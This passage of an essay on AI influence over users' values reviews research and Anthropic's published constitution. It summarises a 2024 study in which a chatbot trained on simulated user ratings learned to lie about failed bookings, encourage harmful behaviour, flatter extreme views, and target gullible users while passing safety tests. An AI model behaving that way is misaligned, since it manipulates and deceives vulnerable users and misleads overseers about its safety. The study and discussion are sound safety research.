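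Another limit is that the people in the model score only the AI's actions. They can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another, so Maria couldn't say that she accepts being argued out of a value but not being soothed out of it. Ashton and Franklin make a related objection to earlier proposals to penalise recommender systems for causing "unnatural" changes. One proposal defined natural changes as those that random recommendations would have produced. Such a penalty ignores what users want their own preferences to be, so it can block changes they would welcome. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could show users what it has learned about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right.

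*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds this idea into a mathematical model of how preferences change, and uses people's meta-preferences to limit what the AI may optimise. It is meant to make the causes of preference change visible and governable without preventing all change. This approach is closest to the view that people should approve of the process of change beforehand, so it has to address the possibility that an AI could change their meta-preferences too. The paper is presented as a first step, and mainly defines what later methods would have to learn, measure and control.

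A system that models its user better may also influence her more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people are more likely to trust a strongly aligned assistant, which gives it more power to shape their values. It also warns that an assistant may have a hidden incentive to make users' preferences more predictable, which would reinforce the values they already hold.

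### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies with good ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

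They tried this in four kinds of conversation:

- Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Others asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and they disliked hearing about errors. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
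- People wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, heard less about the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree with even their most extreme opinions.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. Their background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' hinted that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The chatbot often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

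In history B, an assistant could likewise learn to soothe people like Maria and be frank with everyone else. A company that checked a few hundred typical conversations might find nothing wrong.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Having another language model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

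All of this happened with simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers think such ratings are plausible for a minority of real people, but admit that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment couldn't show anyone's lasting values changing. It supports the first half of history B, in which training produces whatever replies earn good ratings, but not the second half, in which those replies change what Maria thinks she owes her parents. Sharma and colleagues' test of an actual preference model was more reassuring.

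### One developer's written rules

Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and use that description in training. Anthropic does this for its assistant, Claude, with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The constitution's rules on influence draw on most of the six positions.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it too much, but reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn programming. This test is a form of idealised endorsement, and it works well for code because using Claude's code is unlikely to change what the person would endorse. But if Maria has discussed her parents with an assistant every evening for two years, the conversations may have changed what she would endorse,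 and the rule doesn't specify whether her old or new values should guide the reflection. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, had argued in 2021 that ideal reflection may give no single answer.

The ban on manipulation concerns how Claude influences people. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's "beliefs or actions" by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This leaves open which means are illegitimate. Like the EU's ban, the definition doesn't mention values, though changing someone's values will usually change their actions eventually. It also covers only attempts to influence people, and in history B the assistant may have been trying only to give a comforting reply.

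Deception means trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. Maria would probably have objected if she had understood how training shaped the assistant's soothing replies. But if everything the assistant told her was true and left no false impression, it didn't deceive her.

Some rules in Claude's constitution depend on a view of what is good for people. Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to do this. It should treat flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection as care. Few people would object to this list, but it doesn't settle how often Maria should visit her parents. An assistant that kept recommending genuine connection might push her towards more visits, even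 though it should also respect her right to reach her own conclusions.

Anthropic also acknowledges that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It says Claude should therefore be wary of promoting those views and of making everyone think alike. This addresses part of the worry about power, and publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them. But Anthropic decides whether to change the rules, so its users still depend partly on its goodwill, as the slave depends on his kindly master.

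Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude often told people who was in the wrong in their relationships, which is hard to reconcile with helping users reach their own conclusions. Other parts of training can also override rules. For example, a company could tell its assistant not to flatter anyone and still reward the replies Maria liked best.

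If Maria's assistant followed these rules, its conversations with her would look much like history A, with honest information and arguments on both sides. It should also consider people outside the conversation, so it might ask how her mother spends the Sundays when nobody visits. But the assistants that advised the eleven tired visitors could have followed the same rules, and the company might still have cancelled the Sunday bus.
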